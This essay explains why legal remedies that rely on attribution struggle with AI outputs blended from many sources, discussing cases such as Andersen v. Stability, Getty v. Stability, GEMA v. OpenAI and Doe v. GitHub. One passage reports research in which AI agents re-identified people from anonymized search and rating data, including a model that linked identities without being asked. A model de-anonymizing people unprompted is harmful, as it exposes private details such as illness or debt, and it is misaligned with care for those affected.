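# Why remedies built on attribution fail for AI outputs composited from many sources

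## How an AI output comes to have many sources, and what the law asks a claimant to show

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT writes text, Midjourney makes images, and Google's search engine places an AI-written summary above many of its results. Operators are the companies that run such systems and offer their outputs to users. Every output draws on existing material, such as books, photographs, web pages and records of what somebody did. Often no single source supplied the result, which makes the output a composite.

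People bring disputes over AI outputs to courts and regulators under older bodies of law. More than one hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), and most of them challenge the use of works for training. Other people have sued over false statements or complained to privacy regulators. Remedies in all three fields depend on attribution, which means linking an output to something behind it. That link is harder to establish when an output is composited from many sources, and the difficulty varies because each body of law requires a different link.

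### Blending, retrieval and inference

Sources mix most thoroughly during training. A model consists largely of weights, numbers that set how strongly the units of a network affect one another, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann describe how a training algorithm works through the examples, adjusting the weights at each step so that the model describes the data slightly better. A language model practises predicting the next word. After the words "In the summer, I like to go to the", it learns to rate "beach" as likely and "slopes" as unlikely, and it chooses between close candidates such as "beach" and "pool" partly at random. For the diffusion models behind many AI images, the algorithm adds noise to a training image and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at restoring the original.

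A model's weights do not record which training examples changed them. Suppose one weight stands at 0.4120. A Dutch portrait raises it to 0.4121, a photograph of a dog lowers it to 0.4118, and millions of other pictures move it up and down until training ends with it at 0.3907. The finished file contains 0.3907 and nothing about the portrait or the dog. Each new image depends on a great many weights, so thousands of paintings may influence the picture a user gets by asking for an oil portrait of an old sailor. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built one image model from the public-domain art of 744 artists. In experiments like this one, they could often leave out any one creator and get nearly the same picture. Single creators also mattered less as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay.

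Models can reproduce some training items almost exactly, which researchers call memorization. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the model's weights infringing copies. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, the Office's view is that weights can be infringing copies where they embody substantial protected expression. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a model does not store works the way a database does, and that the evidence of memorization comes from deliberate attempts at extraction. One team, for example, got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. That is a fair objection to the idea that a model simply contains its training set. It matters less when an ordinary prompt yields a near-verbatim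 passage, because a reader can compare the two texts without a theory of how weights store works.

Retrieval adds sources later, when the user asks a question. Software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The operator can log which pages went in, and many products show links to them, but a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the page supports it. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" brought up a Google summary that began with "Ja" and described dubious business practices. The city's regional court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those practices. The first page listed was a law firm's warning about somebody else and did not mention the publisher.

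Inference can produce a fact about a person that no source contains. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, which can search and take several steps on their own, could identify people from records without names. Some of the records were search histories that AOL had released years earlier. The researchers chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent identified 10 people whose names the team could confirm from public evidence. In one case the clues were a specialized profession, some local institutions and a few leisure venues. Each clue fitted many people, but public records narrowed the combination to one person. Any searches that person had made about illness, debt or a lawsuit could then be linked to their name.

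The 40 histories were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the general public. In a second, more controlled test, the agent had to find one user among 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers from two film ratings whose stars and dates the team had altered. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for a specialist method from 2008. More troubling for privacy law, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases on another benchmark while doing ordinary analysis, without being asked to identify anyone.

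### Three questions inside the word "attribution"

People use "attribution" for at least three questions: what the output drew on, who made or published it, and whom it copies, depicts or describes.

Attribution to a source depends on how the output was produced, and blending in training can make the source of a particular output impossible to determine. Attribution to the operator depends on conduct, because somebody chose to run the system and show its results. Attribution to a person, or to that person's work, depends mostly on reading or looking at the output. An output may be attributable in one of these ways but not another. The Munich summary had no source page for its central accusation, but it had an operator and it named its victim. A portrait from an image generator may be influenced by every painter in the training set and depict no real person. An AOL user can be identifiable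 even though no record in the chain reveals the user's name.

The Munich court decided its case on the second of these inquiries and treated the summary as Google's own statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability new. The theory was workable because the claimants did not need to trace the accusation to a website. The court observed that they had nobody else to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the statement.

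It can also be hard to say who made an output, because users take part. Lee and colleagues compare two prompts. Somebody who types "elsa and anna from frozen" has chosen the characters, and the operator looks like a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. Somebody who asks for a golden robot that is not C-3PO, and gets C-3PO anyway, has a good argument that the operator's system made the choice. In cases between these two, they concede, the answer depends on which analogy a judge finds persuasive.

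### What each claimant has to prove

A copyright claimant in the United States must identify a particular work that contains original expression. The claimant must then show copying, usually through indirect evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that coincidence or a common source would not explain. The later work must also take enough of the protected expression to be substantially similar. Even then, the defendant may have a defense, most importantly fair use, a flexible exception for uses such as criticism, research and parody. Direct infringement does not require intent, so a person can infringe without knowing it.

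A claimant suing an AI company can show access more easily than similarity. Lee and colleagues point out that training sets are so broad that almost any published or publicly posted work could be in one, although companies often keep the contents secret. Most composites avoid liability because they are not similar enough to the claimant's work. Courts first set aside whatever copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and the stock elements of a genre, and compare only the rest. If a generated portrait resembles a photograph of the same woman, a court would compare the lighting and framing but not her face and hairstyle, which the photographer did not create. The similarity required also varies with the work. Haviv and colleagues explain that copyright protects a factual news report against little more than verbatim copying, but protects a novel with developed characters against some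 rewording as well. According to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), most generative outputs do not infringe because they come from statistical recombination and not from direct copying.

Defamation law has no such requirement about sources. An American claimant must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. A private individual must show at least carelessness, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The claimant must also show harm to reputation, though courts presume it for some accusations. German law protects a company's reputation through a related right, which courts weigh against the speaker's freedom of expression. An order to stop the statement needs no proof of fault, which removed one obstacle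 for the publisher that sued in Munich. The publisher still had to be recognizable, and it was easily recognized because the text named it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives identifiable individuals rights over information that relates to them. Its *CHAPTER I General provisions* defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, alone or with others. An individual can require the controller to correct inaccurate data and, on certain grounds, to erase it. The claimant need not prove that a work was copied or that anyone else read the data. Only human beings have these rights, and the Munich court held that the publishers, as companies, could not use the GDPR.

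Correction is simple when a controller can look up an entry under a name. The same chapter defines a "filing system" as a structured set of personal data that people can search by specific criteria, and a paper archive must meet this definition before the regulation applies. Computer processing needs no such structure, so a model can fall under the regulation without being a filing system. But the controller has no obvious entry to edit, because no weight carries a person's name. Whether the model as a whole contains personal data depends on the case. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes the view that they should examine each model and cannot assume that one trained on personal data is anonymous.

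### Why the law took this shape, and how it coped with human composites

Copyright gives authors control over their expression as an incentive to create, but leaves ideas free because later authors need them. A claim must therefore rest on specific expression. In *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, Geddes (2024) gives the example of Picasso, who could own his Cubist portrait of three women but could not stop others from painting three women in a Cubist manner. She adds that a style usually shows only across a portfolio, while copyright protects single works. Claimants must also prove copying, which protects people who create something similar on their own. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who by magic composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it would be its author.

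Defamation law puts responsibility on the speaker, who can decide whether to make a statement and can check it first. The same reasoning explains why German courts have treated ordinary search results more leniently. A search engine has no dealings with the writers of the pages it lists, and a duty to check every page could make search unworkable. Data protection law similarly puts responsibility on the controller, who holds the records and can change them, while the person described may not know they exist.

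These rules worked for composites that people made by hand. In *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), a photographer sued the artist Jeff Koons over a collage-like painting that included a pair of legs from her magazine photograph. She lost on fair use, but she could identify the photograph and show where it appeared in the painting. In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), a court stopped the sale of a rap album because one track sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's song "Alone Again (Naturally)". The claimant could name the recording, and listeners could hear it in the track.

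George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" is a closer parallel, because nobody could inspect where the tune had come from. It had the melody and harmonic structure of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and a court held Harrison liable for copying it subconsciously. Lee and colleagues think this doctrine suits AI generation quite well, since a model's internals are about as hard to inspect as Harrison's memory. But it helps a claimant only when the output sounds or looks like one earlier work. Some plaintiffs have called image generators collage tools, a comparison that Lee and colleagues consider misleading and say would not prove infringement anyway. A film company once won a case over a pinball machine whose copyrighted artwork appeared in the background of a scene, because the use was too trivial to count. A composite of thousands of slight influences gives a claimant even less to point to.

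### Which question each case turns on

| Case | Question |
|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists against makers of image generators | Source: which work did an output copy? |
| *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers against the makers of a coding assistant | Source: whose copyright notice belongs with the generated code? |
| The MIT experiment on removing artists | Source: would the picture change without one artist? |
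| False AI summaries in Munich and Minnesota | Operator: is the summary the search company's own statement? |
| The Holmen complaint against ChatGPT | Person: what must a controller correct when a model produces falsehoods about someone? |
| Synthetic performers | Person: whom does an invented face or voice depict? |
| Content Credentials, signed records of how a media file came about | Source and maker: what can a file's history establish? |
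| Royalties by measured influence | Source: how much did each contributor matter? |
| The Anthropic book settlement, blanket licenses and levies | Payment: who gets money when nobody traces the outputs? |

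## Copyright: Andersen v. Stability AI and the need to name a copied work

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on behalf of themselves and other artists. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that tracks such lawsuits, describes theirs as the first copyright class action against AI companies. The suit centered on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released in August 2022. DeviantArt, an online art community, had a tool called DreamUp that ran on Stable Diffusion.

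Judge William Orrick summarized the artists' allegations in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The artists alleged that Stability had paid an organization called LAION to scrape more than five billion images from the internet, and had trained on them without licenses. They described the trained model as a compressed store of those images, much like a directory of billions of JPEG files. They called Midjourney "a collage tool" that could only remix and reassemble other people's copyrighted work. They argued that every output was a derivative work because it came entirely from copies. A derivative work is a new work that recasts or adapts an older one, as a translation or a film version does. Only the copyright owner may authorize derivative works.

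Under this theory, the artists would not have needed to trace an output to its sources. If a user asked for a golden retriever on a beach, the resulting picture would infringe the copyright in Andersen's cartoons and in every other protected image in the training set, even if nobody could find any sign of a cartoon in it. But the artists had conceded that an output was generally unlikely to be "a close match" for any specific training image, because the system blends so many. The three companies based much of their defense on that concession.

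### Why the output claims failed

Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the US Copyright Office. Andersen could sue only over sixteen collections she had registered.

Orrick required very little tracing for the training claim. Andersen had not listed which of her cartoons Stability used, but she had searched for her name on the website Have I Been Trained and recognized some of her registered works in the results. Orrick thought that was enough for the time being, because the datasets contained five billion images and he could plausibly infer that LAION had scraped all her registered work that was online. Stability did not dispute that she had properly alleged copying for training, and that claim went forward.

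The artists argued that they didn't need to show that the outputs were substantially similar to their pictures, because Stability had copied whole pictures for training. They relied on an appeals court ruling that proof of substantial similarity is unnecessary where there is evidence of direct copying. That case concerned songs that a business had played from a compact disc and presented live. Orrick rejected the comparison because the earlier case involved observed, wholesale copying and performance of the songs, while the artists had yet to explain how copies of their pictures survived inside the software or reached its users. He also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright, or that every output drew on copyrighted images.

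In his view, even a narrower version of the theory would probably fail without some allegation of similarity. He cited a precedent involving an actual collage, in which the company K2 had altered a photographer's images and fused them with other material in its advertisements. The court called the advertisements derivative works because the photographs were changed "though still recognizable". Even if the artists had proved that their collage metaphor was literally true, and that Stable Diffusion cuts up pictures and pastes them together, they would still have needed an output in which somebody could recognize one of those pictures.

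An artist must name a copied work because of how courts test for similarity. Federal courts in California compare specific expressive elements of the two works and then ask whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find the expression similar. Both steps require a particular original, and an artist who claims that every output infringes has not identified one.

Orrick said the companies had made a strong case for permanently dismissing the output claims, but he noted that the artists had also complained of images close enough to pass as "fakes" of their work. Although they had not alleged that anyone had made a fake of Andersen's work, he let them amend their complaint.

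A group of writers including the comedian Sarah Silverman had meanwhile tried the same argument against Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. *Generating Litigation* (Jarquin, Mello and Maerker, 2024) compares the two cases. The writers argued that because Meta had copied their books in full to train its LLaMA language models, they did not have to show that the models' outputs resembled the books. The court disagreed, citing *Andersen*, and said the writers would have to prove that the outputs contained some portion of their books and were substantially similar to them. The writers also claimed that the models were themselves derivative works, because they could not function without expression taken from the books. The court called this "nonsensical", since nobody could understand a language model as an adaptation of any of the writers' books. The writers dropped that claim in their next complaint.

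*US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May 2026 that US judges were still requiring copyright owners to allege substantial similarity before they could pursue a claim over AI outputs. These rulings are mostly about what a claimant must allege and were made before either side had tested its evidence, so a better-documented claim about outputs could still succeed. Neither case supports the claim that all outputs infringe, whatever they look like.

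### What survived, and why style did not

In November 2023, the artists filed a new complaint with what Orrick had asked for. According to Jarquin and colleagues, it gave more detail on how Stability had allegedly compressed and stored the training images. It also placed artists' works, including one by the fantasy painter Gerald Brom, next to outputs that allegedly infringed them. The artists added Runway AI as a defendant, saying it had helped train Stable Diffusion.

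In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that the companies had not asked him to dismiss the claims about training copies. He also let the artists argue that the model is an infringing copy and that distributing it distributes their works. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, notes that he made both arguments depend on whether the systems contain protected works in some form, which he would examine again on the evidence. DeviantArt objected that it merely used Stability's tool and that a ruling against it would expose countless other users to liability. Orrick rejected this objection because the artists alleged that every version of the model still contained copies or protected elements of their works.

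The artists could also argue that Stability had induced infringement by encouraging other people to infringe. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* reports that Orrick relied partly on public remarks by Stability's chief executive. Against Runway, the artists showed that users could type an artist's name and get pictures mimicking that artist's work. Orrick had suggested in 2023 that such evidence might strengthen their case. When a user names an artist and the system responds with an imitation, the prompt provides a link to the artist that the picture itself may lack.

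The imitation does not necessarily infringe, because copyright protects individual works and not the style they share. Andersen did not invent the simple black-and-white comic, and if she owned that style she could stop other cartoonists who had never seen her work. Orrick made this point when considering a trademark claim, in which the artists argued that the overall look of their work identified them to the public. He wrote that they had "no protection over 'simple, cartoony drawings' or 'gritty fantasy paintings'", but he would let them try to prove that Midjourney's use of that look, together with their names, misled consumers about whether they had endorsed Midjourney. That claim requires no copied picture, but the public must connect the look with one artist. Andersen or Brom may be well known enough for that, but most illustrators in a training set are not.

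The case has moved slowly. Orrick postponed the hearing on summary judgment, where a judge can decide claims without a trial, from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The blog's March calendar, in *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026), lists the same date and adds class certification, the decision on whether the artists may sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

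### Fifty thousand owners in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, met the same obstacle in England, where it sued Stability in January 2023. According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty claimed that Stability had trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 12 million items from its websites, 7.3 million of them copyright works. Many belonged to outside photographers and agencies that had licensed them exclusively to Getty. One such agency, Thomas M. Barwick Inc, asked to represent more than 50,000 of these owners under a procedure that lets one claimant sue for everyone with the "same interest".

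Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused in January 2025. McCormick and Patel (2025), in *RepresentAItive Actions?*, explain that the problem was how Getty's lawyers had defined the group. They defined it as owners whose copyright Stability had infringed, so nobody could tell who belonged to it until the trial was over. If Stability won, the group would have no members and the judgment would bind no one. The judge contrasted this with a 1901 case about growers of fruit, flowers and vegetables at Covent Garden market, where anyone could tell who was a grower before the court decided what rights growers had.

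The claimants' fallback was to identify owners by whether Stability had trained on their works. But Stability admitted only that it had used "at least some" images from Getty's websites, and there was no definitive list of the works used. Each owner would have to show that Stability itself had downloaded a particular work in the United Kingdom. The claim about outputs also needed individual treatment, because the court would have to compare a picture generated from a text prompt with an owner's work to decide whether it infringed that owner's copyright.

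Comparing works one by one is hopeless for 50,000 owners, even if many of them have good claims. A single photographer might afford one comparison if the work were valuable and the copy obvious. Group actions are supposed to help people whose individual losses are too small to sue over, but one could not help here because the owners' cases were not alike. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court judge determines against representative claims*, reports that the judge was open to sample cases on the larger issues, provided the parties could show her how these would work. Orrick may face a similar problem in February 2027, since deciding whether outputs infringe one artist's drawings does little to resolve another artist's claim.

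Getty's case shrank further during the trial in June 2025. Getty dropped its claim that Stability had infringed by training, because the evidence was weak and the training had apparently taken place abroad. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty also dropped its output claim after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the pictures in question. Getty still gained something in practice, because Stability could block particular prompts once Getty identified them. The judge formally dismissed the abandoned claims in January 2026, and English courts still have not decided when an AI image infringes copyright.

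Getty's remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which English law forbids importing or distributing. It said the weights qualified because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains why the judge rejected this argument in November 2025. Something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an article that is imported, but it cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. Training on copyright works had altered the weights, but on the evidence they did not store the works afterwards, and Getty had not argued at trial that they did.

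Getty won part of its trademark claim because some pictures from older versions of Stable Diffusion carried the watermarks that Getty and its iStock business put on their photographs. The judge found infringement in only a few instances. Getty could use these outputs because a watermark identifies its owner and can survive in a picture that otherwise resembles no particular photograph. Getty received permission to appeal on the weights, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

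Getty has done better so far in the United States, where the training apparently happened. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of a separate suit, in which Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs, so copyright and trademark claims both go forward. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) lists a July 2027 hearing on motions to decide the case and a January 2028 trial.

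### Song lyrics in Munich

None of these difficulties arises when an output reproduces one recognizable work. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, among them "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that GEMA's staff typed simple requests into ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and got back the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes.

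The Munich court ruled for GEMA in November 2025 without knowing what was in the training data. It compared the original lyrics with the outputs, found the match too close for coincidence, and concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics. As Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)* explains, GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were stored. This is ordinary copyright reasoning, similar to that in the case over "My Sweet Lord".

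OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and that users receive different answers, but the Munich court was not persuaded. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, although users had asked for each song by name. Under Lee and colleagues' photocopier analogy, much of the blame would fall on such users. The court reasoned instead that OpenAI controlled the process, and that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who types a plain request.

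The remedies were also the usual ones. OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics, in its models and in its answers, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must disclose how extensively it used them and what revenue it earned from them, and it must pay damages. Each order depends on knowing which lyrics are at issue and covers only those nine. GEMA lost only its claim that OpenAI violated the authors' personality rights when ChatGPT attributed altered versions of their lyrics to them. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

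The finding that the model contains copies is the more contested part of the judgment. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook statistical relationships for stored text based on small fragments, one of them a 25-word chorus. He cites an estimate that language models memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would hold around 450 megabytes, far less than the hundreds of gigabytes it trained on. He thinks a copy exists only where people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, and that courts should ask for systematic evidence, such as how often a passage can be extracted.

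The request for better evidence is reasonable, but the arithmetic shows only that a model cannot hold everything it was trained on. A song lyric takes up about two kilobytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes could hold more than 200,000 of them. Famous lyrics are also among the text a model is most likely to memorize, because they are repeated on many web pages. The defendants in *Andersen* made a similar argument when they said that nobody could compress five billion images into a program. That is a good answer to the claim that the program contains every image, but it does little to rebut the claim that it contains a particular one. Wyczik's own test would probably not have protected OpenAI on the outputs either, because anyone who typed the request could read the lyrics.

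Commentators often contrast the Munich and English judgments, and the two courts do seem to think differently about weights, but they also had different evidence. GEMA showed that the model output its lyrics, while the theory Getty took to judgment did not depend on any stored photograph. An English judge shown a near-exact photograph produced by an ordinary prompt would have had a harder question to answer.

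GEMA won again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music-news report, says that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Suno must disclose its profits from the songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno also owes damages, though the amount is undecided and the judgment is not final. News publishers may get similar help. In November 2026, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but such opinions do not bind the court.

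### Whether the wrong lies in the training

Many artists would say that the main wrong was Stability copying their pictures without asking, whether or not the generator ever produced anything that looked like them. This argument has real legal force because training involves making copies, so a claimant can name the work and the copier without mentioning any output. This is why Andersen's training claim survived from the beginning, while her theory about outputs failed. For the training claim, she needs to know whether her cartoons were in the training set, and she could search for them because LAION's datasets were open to inspection. Where a company keeps its training data secret, the claimant has to get the list of training files through litigation or, like GEMA, infer its contents from the model's outputs.

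The difficulty in the United States is fair use, on which judges have disagreed. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but refused to excuse the company's pirated copies, according to Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing*. The case then settled. In *Kadrey*, Meta won summary judgment because the writers had too little evidence of harm to their market. But the judge warned that it was hard to justify copying books without permission to build a hugely valuable tool that could produce an endless stream of competing works, as Barceló (2026) notes in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

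In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling helps Andersen but does not decide her claim.

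Whitford notes that AI companies welcome the similarity requirement partly because infringing outputs could also weaken their fair use defense of training. A company whose model regularly reproduces whole songs has trouble arguing that the model only learned from them. The connection between outputs and training was closer in Munich, where the court accepted that compiling training data falls under a European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but held that the exception does not cover works a model has memorized. GEMA therefore won its claim over the model on the basis of the same nine matches that won its claim over the outputs.

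Where a model is trained also matters. Getty's English claim over training failed largely because the copying seems to have happened in the United States, and developers can choose where they train.

The training argument is a good one and may yet win large sums, but it addresses a different complaint from the one about composited outputs. A successful claim would compensate people for having been copied, whatever the model later does. An illustrator whose style thousands of users request by name has the same kind of claim as one no user has heard of. The argument fails if a developer licenses its training pictures or a court excuses the copying. The developer could then sell a new picture in Andersen's style, and she could sue only if it came too close to one of her cartoons or misled people about her part in it.

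## Credit: Doe v. GitHub and the removal of copyright notices

Many programmers give their code away and ask only that their names stay on it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest website for hosting such open-source software. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller explains that open-source licenses usually let other people use and change the code, as long as every copy or adaptation includes the license, with the author's name and copyright notice. Unlike Andersen, who sued over copying she had never allowed, the programmers who sued GitHub had already allowed copying and complained about the missing names.

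### What section 1202 prohibits

Section 1202 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), restricts the removal of copyright management information. This information includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it, when they accompany a copy of the work. A photographer's credit line counts, and so does the comment block at the top of a code file.

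The section prohibits deliberately removing or altering this information without permission. It also prohibits distributing copies of a work while knowing that somebody has removed the information. A person who crops the photographer's name off a picture may be liable, and so may a dealer who knowingly sells the cropped version.

The claimant must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" (quoted in slides by the law professor Jorge Contreras, 2026). In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers complained that software for property listings stripped the data embedded in their pictures. They lost because they could not show that the company knew or should have known that this would lead to infringement.

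A claimant who clears these hurdles can choose fixed damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss, which helps people who give their software away. Most courts also do not require copyright registration, which McKernan and Ortiz had skipped. Damages add up quickly when a system has many users. *Computer Coders Appeal $9 Billion Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) put the exposure in the GitHub case above $9 billion. The programmers' first complaint reached that figure by assuming that 1.2 million users had each received one offending output and counting three violations per output, for the missing name, notice and license terms, at the minimum rate.

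### What the programmers argued

The programmers sued anonymously in November 2022 over a coding assistant called Copilot. GitHub and OpenAI developed it together from Codex, an OpenAI model, and trained it on billions of lines of public code. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes repeated this code without its copyright notices, and their complaint included examples of their own code that they said it had reproduced "essentially verbatim".

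The plaintiffs did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case did not directly raise fair use. This worries Bersh (2026), who argues in *Beyond Infringement* that courts should decide the main copyright question about AI on its merits, and that Congress never meant section 1202 to settle it.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202 claims in January 2024 and again that June. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that he held the section applies only to identical copies. The programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. Other trial judges had read the section differently, and in September 2024 Tigar let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over. Venable's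 *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this one of the first such appeals involving AI.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, supported the programmers. Its brief objected that GitHub was excusing the removal of notices on a massive scale because the copies were not identical to the originals. The objection has force, because a strict identity rule would excuse someone who took a 500-line file, deleted the notice and renamed one variable, even though Congress prohibited exactly that.

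The companies' supporters worried about a duty to credit anything that looks similar. Two programmers who independently write a routine to sort a list will often produce nearly the same lines, though neither has removed the other's name. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for the companies, argues in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that section 1202 does not require notices on new works because they resemble old ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the plaintiffs' reading of the section. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) celebrated that reading's defeat on the group's behalf.

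### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The appeals court ruled for the companies on September 16, 2026, though it accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. A New York judge had been stricter on this point in 2024, when she dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story, partly because she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any one article out of so many.

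The programmers lost because of how the court interpreted "remove." Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, so it has nothing to remove. A claimant must allege facts showing that somebody removed the information from a copy of an existing work. Showing that a similar or derivative work lacks it is not enough. According to CCIA, the court left open the possibility that similarity could be circumstantial evidence of removal.

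The ruling is sensible for composites but hard on programmers whose code comes back nearly word for word. If Copilot prints forty lines of a programmer's file without the copyright notice at the top, the user has the programmer's expression but doesn't know whose it is, which is what the license was written to prevent. But because the model produced those lines one small piece at a time, the programmer will struggle to show that there was ever a notice to remove.

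An ordinary infringement claim suits that programmer better. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had released model railroad software under a license that required credit, and an appeals court held that a company that ignored such terms could be liable for copyright infringement. A programmer bringing this claim would still have to show substantial similarity and overcome a fair use defense.

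Another theory concerns the preparation of training data, where an engineer who deletes a notice from a file has plainly removed it. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not raised it properly, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports, so it remains open to other claimants. In *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI*, a New York judge let a news organization proceed after it alleged that OpenAI had collected articles with software that extracts the main text and omits the author's name. A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta over notices missing from its training data but let him try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Like Andersen's claim over training, these suits concern what went into the model.

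Two breach-of-contract claims survive in the GitHub case. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling one day after it came out, against music publishers who accuse the company of removing notices from song lyrics. The judge was due to hear the parties on October 21. The GitHub ruling does not affect the publishers' conventional infringement claim over 499 named lyrics.

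### A function with five parents

Even a court that sided with the programmers would have trouble applying the rule to code with many sources. Suppose a user asks Copilot for a function that downloads a file and tries again if the connection fails. Copilot writes twelve lines, and the basic loop resembles code in five open-source projects. The first project also doubles the waiting time after each failure, the second adds a random delay, the third gives up after six attempts, the fourth writes to a log, and the fifth deletes the half-finished file. Copilot's function has all five features, and no project contains the whole function.

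Each project's notice describes a different file by a different person. Copying only the first would credit its author with four features she did not write. Copying all five would suggest that five people wrote the function together and might bind the user to incompatible terms. Four of the licenses require only credit, while the fifth requires anyone who adapts its code to publish the result under the same license. It would be odd if one line about deleting a file triggered that requirement. Most of the borrowed features are also techniques, which copyright does not protect.

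The example favors the programmers, because real training would blend far more than five projects and leave no list of them. If the twelve lines had come almost unchanged from the third project, the answer would be easy, since there would be one author and one notice. GitHub already offers a tool for such cases, which compares a Copilot suggestion of about 150 characters with public code and either blocks a match or shows the user the matching projects and their licenses. The tool can't help with the blended function, which has no match.

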